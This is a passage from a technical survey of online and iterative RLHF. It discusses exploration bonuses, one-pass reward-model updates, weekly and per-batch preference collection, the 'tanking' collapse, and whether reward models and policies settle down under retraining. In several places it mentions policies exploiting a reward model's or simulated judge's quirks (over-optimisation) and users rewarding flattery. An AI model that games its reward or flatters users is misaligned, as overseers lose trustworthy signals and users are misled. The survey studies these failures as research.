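Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce, and $C$ measures how hard they are to cover. It is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any of these policies gives it. In the example with two responses, $C$ is at most 2, so the wait is no longer exponential.

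The guarantee assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the best policy is among those considered, and that no policy's probabilities differ from the original model's by more than a fixed factor. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which is hard for such an objective. The formula leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, a much better response wins almost every time, so the results give little information about the size of its advantage. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this factor. Xie and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much XPO helps a real language model.

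### Problems with exploration bonuses

Some bonuses meant to encourage exploration don't do so. One common bonus favours reward models that make the best achievable score high. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that it doesn't change the resulting policies under the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty. Because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, adding a constant to every score increases the bonus without affecting the comparisons or the policy. With several other penalties, the bonus pushes the policy back towards the original model.

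They propose that a bonus should push hardest towards responses that have rarely appeared. In their experiments, a bonus designed this way generally produced better language models than passive exploration, and its best version beat XPO and two related methods. But their proof doesn't seem to apply to the XPO term shown above. That term acts directly on the policy's probabilities, so adding a constant to the scores cannot optimise it.

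A bonus can also lead to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan studied VPO, a method that draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose response A is the best, B and C are equally poor, and the method measures uncertainty relative to A. It favours B and C because of this uncertainty, but then it mostly compares them with each other rather than with A. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this can continue for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range divided by $\beta$.

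Comparing each new response with one from the original model, as XPO does, avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose the original model nearly always writes a response with a reward of 0, and two better responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Under Bradley–Terry, the first loses to the original response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000. Telling them apart this way would take thousands of judgements, whereas if people compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

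Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the standard of comparison improves during training. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero, and that the bound does not depend exponentially on any other quantity. But the proof covers a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. A language model can write far too many different responses for this bound to be useful in practice.

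Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, separates exploration from training. One policy searches for responses that would be most informative to compare with the previous policy's. The main policy is then trained to maximise its advantage over the previous policy under the least favourable reward model that still fits the judgements. This lets the system collect judgements on uncertain behaviour without rewarding the main policy for it.

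### Updating the reward model without old comparisons

Choosing each query from the latest uncertainty estimates requires updating the reward model often. The standard approach is to refit the model to every comparison collected so far, so each update takes more computation than the last. Refitting after each of 6,400 judgements would require processing about 20 million comparisons in total, even with a single pass through the data each time.

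Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, replace this with a one-pass update. They represent a response as a fixed list of numbers from a language model and calculate its reward as a weighted sum. If $z$ is the difference between the two responses' lists and $y$ is 1 when the judge prefers the first and 0 otherwise, the weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\mathcal H^{-1}\big(\sigma(z^\top\theta)-y\big)z,$$

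where $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $\mathcal H$ summarises how much past comparisons have revealed about each direction in $z$, so the weights move less in directions that the system already knows well. The system can then discard the comparison. Each update takes the same time however many came before, and storage doesn't grow. The same matrix guides the next query, which is the pair with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top\mathcal H^{-1}z}$, meaning the pair whose difference past comparisons have covered least.

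The researchers tested this with Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and 6,400 comparisons from an existing dataset.

| Method | Choice of queries | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Random | 69.51% | 4,876 s |
| Refitting | Most uncertain | 69.82% | 4,982 s |
| One pass | Random | 68.97% | 1,456 s |
| One pass | Most uncertain | 70.43% | 1,489 s |

The one-pass method cut the time by about 70% without losing accuracy. Choosing uncertain queries added about 1.5 percentage points to its accuracy, but only 0.3 points with refitting. The accuracy figures measure how well the reward model predicts choices, and Rahtz found that good predictions don't guarantee that a policy can learn from the model. The theory also requires the lists of numbers to stay fixed. If the underlying network changed as well, the system might need the comparisons it had thrown away.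 The final version of *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* adds tests with a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another dataset.

### The first queries

*B-Pref* notes that a judge can't convey much by comparing clips of an untrained robot. This is why PEBBLE has the robot explore before the first query. Ibarz and colleagues started from human demonstrations instead.

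In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) collect 50,000 steps from a random policy and label every step with the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these labels before anyone answers a query, so it already gives random behaviour a low reward. The same steps go into the agent's replay buffer, and the agent trains briefly. This changes its behaviour, so the first clips people see are not just more random behaviour.

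Muslimani and Taylor added this pretraining to PEBBLE and three related methods on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 method-task combinations and did not significantly harm either in the rest. In a separate test on the Walker with numerical ratings, leaving out either the reward pretraining or the agent's practice gave worse results.

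They also recruited 16 people to train agents either to balance a pole on a cart, using 48 queries, or to swing up a pendulum, using 40. Pretraining beat plain PEBBLE on both tasks, in either learning speed or final performance. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on learning from preferences and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

Labelling every step as the worst possible is sometimes wrong, because even a random policy occasionally does something useful. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small. The pretraining also worked with data from agents partly trained on related tasks, such as data from a Walker learning to stand when the new task was walking. Those agents had reached only 15–20% of a fully trained agent's score, so the results don't show how well the method would work with data that contained much good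 behaviour.

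## Training language models as judgements arrive

Joint learning is simpler in some ways when the policy is a language model answering a single prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, whereas two clips of a robot often start from different situations. The task ends with the response, so a training method can use the reward model's score directly instead of estimating future rewards. This avoids the outdated value estimates that slow PEBBLE down.

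The model is also competent before anyone judges it. It has learned from a large body of text, and usually from example answers too, so even its first responses are worth comparing. The danger is that training damages what it already knows, or pushes it towards strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the policy trains on

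$$\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The policy that makes the best trade-off, as given by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores 0.5 more than another becomes about 148 times more likely relative to it. A response that the starting model would never write stays at zero, however high its score.

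The penalty can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set $\beta$ to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1. If two responses were otherwise equally preferred, a difference of 0.1 would mean a 52.5% preference for the higher-scoring one. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

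### Weekly rounds

The work by Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, is the best-known early example of periodic collection for a language model. Paid workers chatted with a model of 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers gathered three sets of comparisons for helpfulness:

- 44,000 of responses from a model that had not yet trained on human preferences
- 52,000 in which a reward model had first picked the best of several responses, most often 16
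- 22,000 of responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks.

In each weekly round, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies. They called this "online" but noted that they trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the same one.

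The researchers wanted comparisons between good responses because reward models had become less reliable at high scores, probably from having seen few responses of that quality. The later comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with people's choices on 74% of test pairs from the first set, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's responses less varied, so the researchers gave the workers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

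Workers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies had also been trained on more data and with better settings. To control for this, the researchers trained one policy using the 44,000 comparisons in the first set, and another using about 15,000 from each of the three sets, keeping everything else equal. Workers clearly preferred the second policy.

This is good evidence that it matters which model wrote the responses people compare. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, because a third of the mixture came from the simpler method of picking the best of several responses. The workers may also have become better judges during the project, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

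Rounds also suit the way companies buy human judgements. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with a batch of data each week. The buyer and supplier use the first batches to agree on what they want, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Suppliers schedule their workers weeks ahead, so it is hard to ask for a few more comparisons whenever the policy changes. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, notes that production systems usually go through the process more than once.

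Groups outside the large companies could seldom afford this. Dong and colleagues published an open recipe that used a reward model in place of human judges. They first trained the reward model on public collections of comparisons. Then, in each of three rounds, the current policy generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. They trained the policy on all the resulting pairs with DPO. Training continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time without making the results worse.

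The policy started from Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a stronger system, it won 31.3% of comparisons after adjustment for length. A version trained with DPO on a fixed dataset won 22.5%, and the model before either kind of training won 10.2%. These scores depend heavily on the judge. When the judge was configured differently, the first policy scored 37.2% instead of 31.3%.

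The reward model in this recipe never changed, so the new labels in each round added no information about what people want. The recipe's success shows that a policy can benefit from having its latest responses judged even when the reward model is not updated.

### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut the interval between updates from a week to 64 choices. Their policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, already trained on example answers but not on preferences. The reward model began as a copy of the same network, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. The 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and summarising.

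In their online regime, one cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the software shows two of the 16, picked at random, to the simulated judge.
2. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
3. The updated reward model scores all the responses. For each prompt, the policy learns from the judged pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
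4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, which nobody judges. It learns from the pair with the highest and lowest scores and from the pair with the second-highest and second-lowest.

A batch of 64 choices therefore gives the policy 256 pairs to learn from.

The reward model's update is the usual Bradley–Terry one. If the judge chose $Y$ over $Y'$ for prompt $X$, its parameters $\phi$ move in the direction

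$$\Delta\phi=\nabla_\phi\ln p_\phi(Y\succ Y'\mid X),$$

which makes that choice more probable. The policy's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta=\Big(p_\phi(Y\succ Y'\mid X)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)-\beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)_\ell .$$

The bracket is the reinforcement signal, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The signal is positive if the reward model predicts that $Y$ will beat $Y'$. The policy learns from this prediction even when the judge has seen the pair, so one surprising choice by the judge affects the policy only through the reward model.

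The second term is the penalty for drifting, added up over each position $\ell$ in the response. It compares the policy with an anchor $\bar\theta$, which is a running average of the policy's own parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

If $\eta$ were 0.99, the weight of each earlier set of parameters would halve about every 69 updates. Bai et al. and Dong et al. measured drift from a fixed starting model, which limits how far the policy can go. A moving anchor limits how quickly the policy changes, but the policy can still move a long way over thousands of updates.

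### Tanking and the small constant

Without $\varepsilon$, online training goes well for a while and then the policy's win rate collapses, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Adding $\varepsilon$ prevented the collapse at the full learning rate. It also gave better final results than going back to a version of the policy from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate, which delays the collapse.

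Their paper gives no derivation of why such a small change works, but the update rule suggests an explanation. The policy trains on every pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $Y$ a probability $p$ of winning, it gives $Y'$ a probability of $1-p$. Leaving out the penalty, the two updates add up to

$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\nabla_\theta\big[\ln\pi_\theta(Y)-\ln\pi_\theta(Y')\big]+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\big[\ln\pi_\theta(Y)+\ln\pi_\theta(Y')\big].$$

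With $\varepsilon=0$, only the first part remains, and it trains just the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose these are −10 and −11, and training changes them to −14 and −17. The gap has grown from 1 to 3, as intended, but both responses have become much less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be worse than either. The second part pushes the probability of both responses up.

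For $p=0.8$ and an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the signals are +0.35 for the better response and −0.25 for the worse one, instead of +0.30 and −0.30. At $p=0.52$, where the reward model can hardly distinguish the two responses, the signals are +0.07 and +0.03, so the policy becomes more likely to write both.

Both responses in a pair do become less likely in practice under DPO, whose loss also depends only on the gap. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average over ten runs. In a more realistic test, they trained a version of the model to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest when the model represented the two responses similarly. Online training could be especially prone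 to this effect, because two responses from the same policy to the same prompt will often be similar.

One objection to this explanation is that adding a constant to every signal changes nothing on average if the responses come from exactly the policy being trained. Making one response more likely makes others less likely, and over many samples these effects cancel. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) restates this well-known result and shows that it fails when the responses come from another source, such as an older version of the policy.

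The responses in the Gemma experiments were fresh, but they were not exact samples from the policy. The software chose each token (a word or part of a word) from only the five most likely. If $P_5$ is the total probability of those five, the average effect of $\varepsilon$ on a randomly sampled response is to push in the direction

$$\varepsilon\sum_\ell\nabla_\theta\ln P_5^{(\ell)}.$$

This raises the combined probability of the five most likely tokens at every position, which counteracts any shift of probability towards unlikely ones. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses makes the training pairs less like ordinary samples.

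A theorem by Arnal and colleagues is consistent with this. They studied a policy that learns from another policy's responses, with a signal equal to the reward minus a baseline $V$. When $V$ is below the average reward, the policy improves and keeps a range of responses. When $V$ reaches the average, the range suddenly shrinks, usually to a single response. In the rule for Gemma, the signals for a pair and its reverse average zero without $\varepsilon$, which corresponds to $V$ equal to the average reward. Any positive $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $V$ below the average, where the policy keeps a range of responses. The proof covers a simple list of responses from a fixed source, so it doesn't establish that this happened to Gemma, but experiments with two language models on reasoning tasks agreed with the theorem.

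The same theory explains why $\varepsilon$ should be small. A very low baseline makes learning much slower, because the policy mostly imitates the responses it is given. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret lowering the baseline as a form of caution that keeps the policy near responses the data cover well. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), however, argues that a baseline low enough to guarantee stability also removes most of what the policy could learn from bad responses, and recommends reweighting the examples instead.

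Asghari and colleagues describe their update as a variant of PMPO, a method from *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024). PMPO gives accepted and rejected responses separate weights. It can learn from rejected responses alone, but only with a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, since a rejection doesn't show which response should replace the bad one. A reference model that moves with the policy protects less against a slow decline than a fixed one, because it gets worse as the policy does.

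None of this rules out other causes of tanking, such as a policy that learns to exploit the reward model. Asghari and colleagues report how the win rate changed, but the direct test would be to measure whether the judged responses became less likely, which they do not report.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

The fourth regime keeps the online updates but changes which two responses the judge sees. This requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. A full ensemble of 100 nine-billion-parameter networks would take far too much compute, so Asghari and colleagues put 100 pairs of small networks on top of one shared large network. The small networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

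Each pair has a prior network, whose random parameters never change, and a second network that trains on the choices. Adding each pair's outputs to the main score gives 100 slightly different reward models. Where there are many choices, the trained networks learn to cancel the random parts, so the 100 models give similar scores. Elsewhere the random parts remain and the scores differ. This design may avoid the excessive similarity that Gleave and Irving suspected in their own ensemble.

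For each prompt, the software considers every pair among the 16 responses, 120 in all, and asks about

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[p_\phi(Y\succ Y'\mid X,Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ runs over the 100 models. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

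This is the infomax rule, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the group's 2024 experiments with an unchanging language model. The rule works better here, perhaps because the policy keeps improving and so fewer queries are wasted on poor responses. The 2026 paper doesn't compare the two rules.

### How much feedback this saved

To measure progress, the researchers had each policy and the original Gemma model answer 1,000 new prompts. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated judge would prefer the policy's response to the original model's. All three regimes that collected judgements of updated policies did much better than offline training, and the one with uncertainty-based queries did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, or about 310 updates, it matched offline training on 200,000 choices.

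The regimes differed in more than the timing of the judgements:

| Regime | Pair shown to the judge | Pairs that train the policy | Uses $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random, from the starting model | Random, from the current policy | No |
| Periodic | Random, from the last round's policy | Random, from the current policy | No |
| Online | Random two of 16, from the current policy | Judged pairs, and high scorers against low scorers | Yes |
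| Online with uncertainty-based queries | Most uncertain two of 16, from the current policy | As for online | Yes |

The comparison between offline and periodic training best isolates the effect of fresh judgements, because both use the same update rule. Moving from periodic to online training also changes which pairs train the policy and adds $\varepsilon$, so the tenfold saving comes from the combined changes. Asghari and colleagues tried to make each regime perform as well as possible, and they let the offline method keep its best intermediate policy instead of its last one.

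The abstract also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices. That is a projection. The researchers fitted the curve

$$\text{win rate}=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and then extended both curves. According to the projection, offline training would need a billion choices to match the new method's million. That is 5,000 times more than anyone gave it in the experiments.

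The estimated 1,000-fold saving is very sensitive to $b$. The measured saving is tenfold, and it is much more certain: the new method with 20,000 choices matched offline training with 200,000. Extrapolating from that match to a 1,000-fold saving requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold.

A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the simulated judge, supplying the choices and scoring the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would therefore raise its win rate without becoming more helpful. The simulated choices also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to people because the simulator is far more complex than the model being trained.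 The simulator's complexity makes the task harder to solve by imitation, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores.

### Updating the policy without a reward model

An online system can also skip the reward model and update the policy directly after each comparison. In theory, this needn't change the result. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* shows that a single policy update can combine the steps of fitting a reward and then optimising a policy.

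The best-known version is online AI feedback (OAIF), which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current policy writes two responses, a second language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy immediately. The updated policy then writes the next two responses. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises OAIF for reducing the judge's opinion to a choice between two responses and for using losses designed for fixed data. It has the judge give a numerical score instead. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses written comments instead of scores. Its model learns to write responses that would earn a given comment, and is then trained further on writing responses that would earn praise.

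Asghari and colleagues tried updating their policy without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of their online method. One likely reason is that a direct method can learn only from pairs people have judged. With a reward model, the same 64 choices produced 256 training pairs, half of them for prompts that no judge had seen. Dong and colleagues also conjecture that reward models usually generalise better than policies, since recognising a good response is easier than writing one. Their recipe uses DPO to update the policy but a reward model to label the pairs.

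The finding is strongly suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from one group's attempts on one model and the paper doesn't describe how they tuned the alternatives. Direct methods have also continued to improve. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) compared five of them over three rounds, starting from a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model. A version that corrects for wrong labels, over-optimism and long answers beat both ordinary online DPO and XPO, but the study did not include a method that trains a reward model alongside the policy.

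### Learning from live users

A deployed chatbot receives judgements continuously, at no extra cost. Lambert notes that many applications ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or show them two responses to choose from. Companies train on these answers in some applications and only use them to compare models in others. *Position* (2026) argues that systems which receive such feedback should keep learning from it, rather than wait for engineers to decide when to retrain. Learning from users is riskier than learning from paid judges with instructions, because users may reward flattery.

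Published systems have so far implemented only parts of live learning. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' replies to earlier responses, together with those users' past conversations. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, and its stated next step is a continually updated model.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does update after each turn, but it updates only a small record of the user's preferences, which affects the stored memories that the agent retrieves. The software estimates a reward between −1 and 1 from the user's next message, mainly by looking for words that express pleasure or annoyance. The reward counts for less if the message seems to be about something else. After a very negative message, the software estimates a 90% chance that memory retrieval was at fault if it had found no relevant memory,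 and 20% if it had found one, since the problem was then more likely in the response. These rules for estimating approval stay fixed while the record of the user's preferences changes.

Users also normally see only one response, so they can't compare it with another. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies agents that make one attempt at each task and receive one piece of feedback. A single attempt reveals little about what else might have worked. In the proposed method, the agent makes further attempts internally, scores them using the user's feedback, and learns from those scores. This gives it more to learn from without asking the user again, but if it misjudges its attempts, it learns from incorrect scores.

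## Whether the reward and the policy settle down

In joint learning, each reward model shapes the policy, and the policy's behaviour shapes the next reward model. The reward model might eventually stop changing, or it and the policy might keep changing each other indefinitely.

### Predictions that change their own data

Researchers study such loops as performative prediction, where a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Using the model changes the bank's data, so the bank retrains the model, and the data change again.

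Let $D(\phi)$ be the data that result from using a model with parameters $\phi$. In joint learning, $\phi$ describes the reward model, and $D(\phi)$ consists of pairs of clips or responses from a policy trained on it, together with people's choices. Each retraining step fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_t)}\,\ell(z;\phi),$$

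where $\ell$ is the loss on one piece of data $z$. A model is stable if this step returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a biased coin. The chance of heads is $\tfrac12+bX+s\theta X$, where $X$ is a visible feature equal to 1 or −1, and the forecast is $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The parameter $s$ sets how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The stable forecast has $\theta=b/(1-s)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=b/(1-2s)$. If $b$ and $s$ are both 0.2 and $X$ is 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated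 forecast makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply these definitions to language models. They note that a policy would not over-optimise a stable reward model, because the model would still best fit the behaviour its policy produces. But the model could be badly wrong about any other behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model.

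### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, $s$.** If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the data change by at most $sd$. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, $L$.** This limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
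- **Strong convexity, $m$.** This is the least curvature the loss has in any direction. A higher value means a more sharply defined minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$s<\frac{m}{L}.$$

A change of $d$ in the parameters moves the data by at most $sd$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $Lsd$. With curvature $m$, the minimum then moves by at most $Lsd/m$. If $Ls/m$ is below 1, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most $Ls/m$. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three requirements is missing. When the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most a constant times $s/m$.

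A case with one number shows both outcomes. Suppose $x$ is the reward for some behaviour. The higher it is, the more often the policy behaves that way, and people who judge by comparison with recent behaviour then rate it lower. If their rating is $1-ax$ and the reward model fits it exactly, the next value is

$$x_{t+1}=1-a\,x_t.$$

For squared error, $m$ and $L$ are equal, so the condition is that $a$ is less than 1. The table starts from 0 and includes two remedies for the unstable case.

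| | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 2/3 |
| $a=1.5$ | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.63 | 3.44 | −4.16 | Swings ever wider around 0.4 |
| $a=1.5$, with a penalty on large values | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| $a=1.5$, fitted to all ratings so far | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

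With $a=1.5$, the stable value of 0.4 still exists, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.5. Adding a penalty of $\delta x^2$ to the squared error makes retraining converge whenever $a$ is below $1+\delta$, and the table uses $\delta=1$. The penalty comes from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), which analyses a general version of this rule. It also moves the stable value from 0.4 to 0.29. In this simple setting, two successive updates are enough to work out $a$ and recover the original stable value.

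The last row fits each new value to the average of all the ratings so far, so one extreme round has less influence as more ratings come in. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

### Why policy training can break the condition

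Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates the limit on sensitivity, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy. Suppose two responses score 1.00 and 0.99. A policy that simply maximises the score always writes the first. If new judgements raise the second score by 0.02, the policy always writes the second instead, and all the behaviour people see changes.

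A penalty for drifting from the starting model softens the switch. If that model writes the two responses equally often and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy writes the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\beta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores. With $\beta=0.1$, the change in scores lowers this probability only from 52.5% to 47.5%. With $\beta=0.0001$, the value Wolf and colleagues used, it falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Real training stops well before the policy reaches this optimum, so the actual change would be smaller. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a more general result for a bonus that rewards randomness: the best policy becomes unique, and the rate at which it changes with the reward has a limit. Regularisation also helps when the policy changes the environment itself. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement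 Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective then converges to a stable policy.

A further difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry loss cannot be strongly convex without an added penalty, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and the loss is therefore flat in one direction. These difficulties mean that the theorem can't guarantee convergence, though a particular system may still converge.

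Preference learning should be easier than the toy case in one respect. If people's standards stay fixed, the policy changes which behaviour they see but not how they judge it. Hardt shows that changing how often items appear doesn't alter the best prediction for any of them, provided every item keeps appearing and the model can fit each one separately. By the same reasoning, a reward model with unlimited capacity and unlimited judgements would learn the same preferences from any policy that occasionally tried every behaviour, so the loop would settle after one round.

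Reward models have limited capacity and data, so they fit common behaviour more closely than rare behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to one policy's behaviour is not the best fit to the next policy's, so training may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited judgements of the original policy's behaviour.

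### Over-optimisation across four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested what happens in practice with periodic collection. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, already trained on example answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Each of four rounds worked as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge picks the better.
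2. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others, learns from the comparisons.
3. The policy trains on the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, with the weak penalty mentioned above.

Every 300 steps, the learned reward model and the judge both scored the policy's responses to 2,000 new instructions, as a check for over-optimisation. Most versions were run eight times.

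The researchers varied which comparisons the reward model learns from, how to use the reward models from earlier rounds, and which policy to start from. For the starting policy, one option was to mix the parameters of two earlier policies:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the policy's parameters before and after the previous round of training. Setting $\eta$ to 1 simply continues from the latest policy.

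| Choice | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only | Much better than a single round |
| | A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than latest only |
| | All rounds together | Best |
| Reward | Latest reward model | Much better than a single round |
| | Average score from all rounds' models | Little gain with small models, close to the best option with larger ones |
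| | Lowest score from any round's model | Improved greatly with larger models, coming close to the best option |
| | One model with averaged parameters | About the same as the latest model |
| Starting policy | The original model | Most reliable |
| | A mixture of earlier policies | Improved each round on average, but badly over-optimised runs did not recover |
| | The latest policy | Average score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

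In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed below zero once its divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergences. The gap between the learned score and the judge's score narrowed with each round. However, most versions improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

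The reward model trained on all the comparisons had 4,000 by the last round instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage probably comes from having more data, as the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest. The version trained on only the latest comparisons is therefore more informative about fresh judgements. It had 1,000 comparisons in every round and still did much better in the fourth than in the first. There were only four runs of this version, but the improvement was large.

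When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its responses had by then become less varied, so it had few alternatives to learn from. When the policy restarted from the original model and trained on the same kind of sampled comparisons, it improved in every round. Restarting prevents one round's damage from carrying over, but it also discards any useful behaviour the policy has learned. Bai and colleagues had likewise trained new policies each week.

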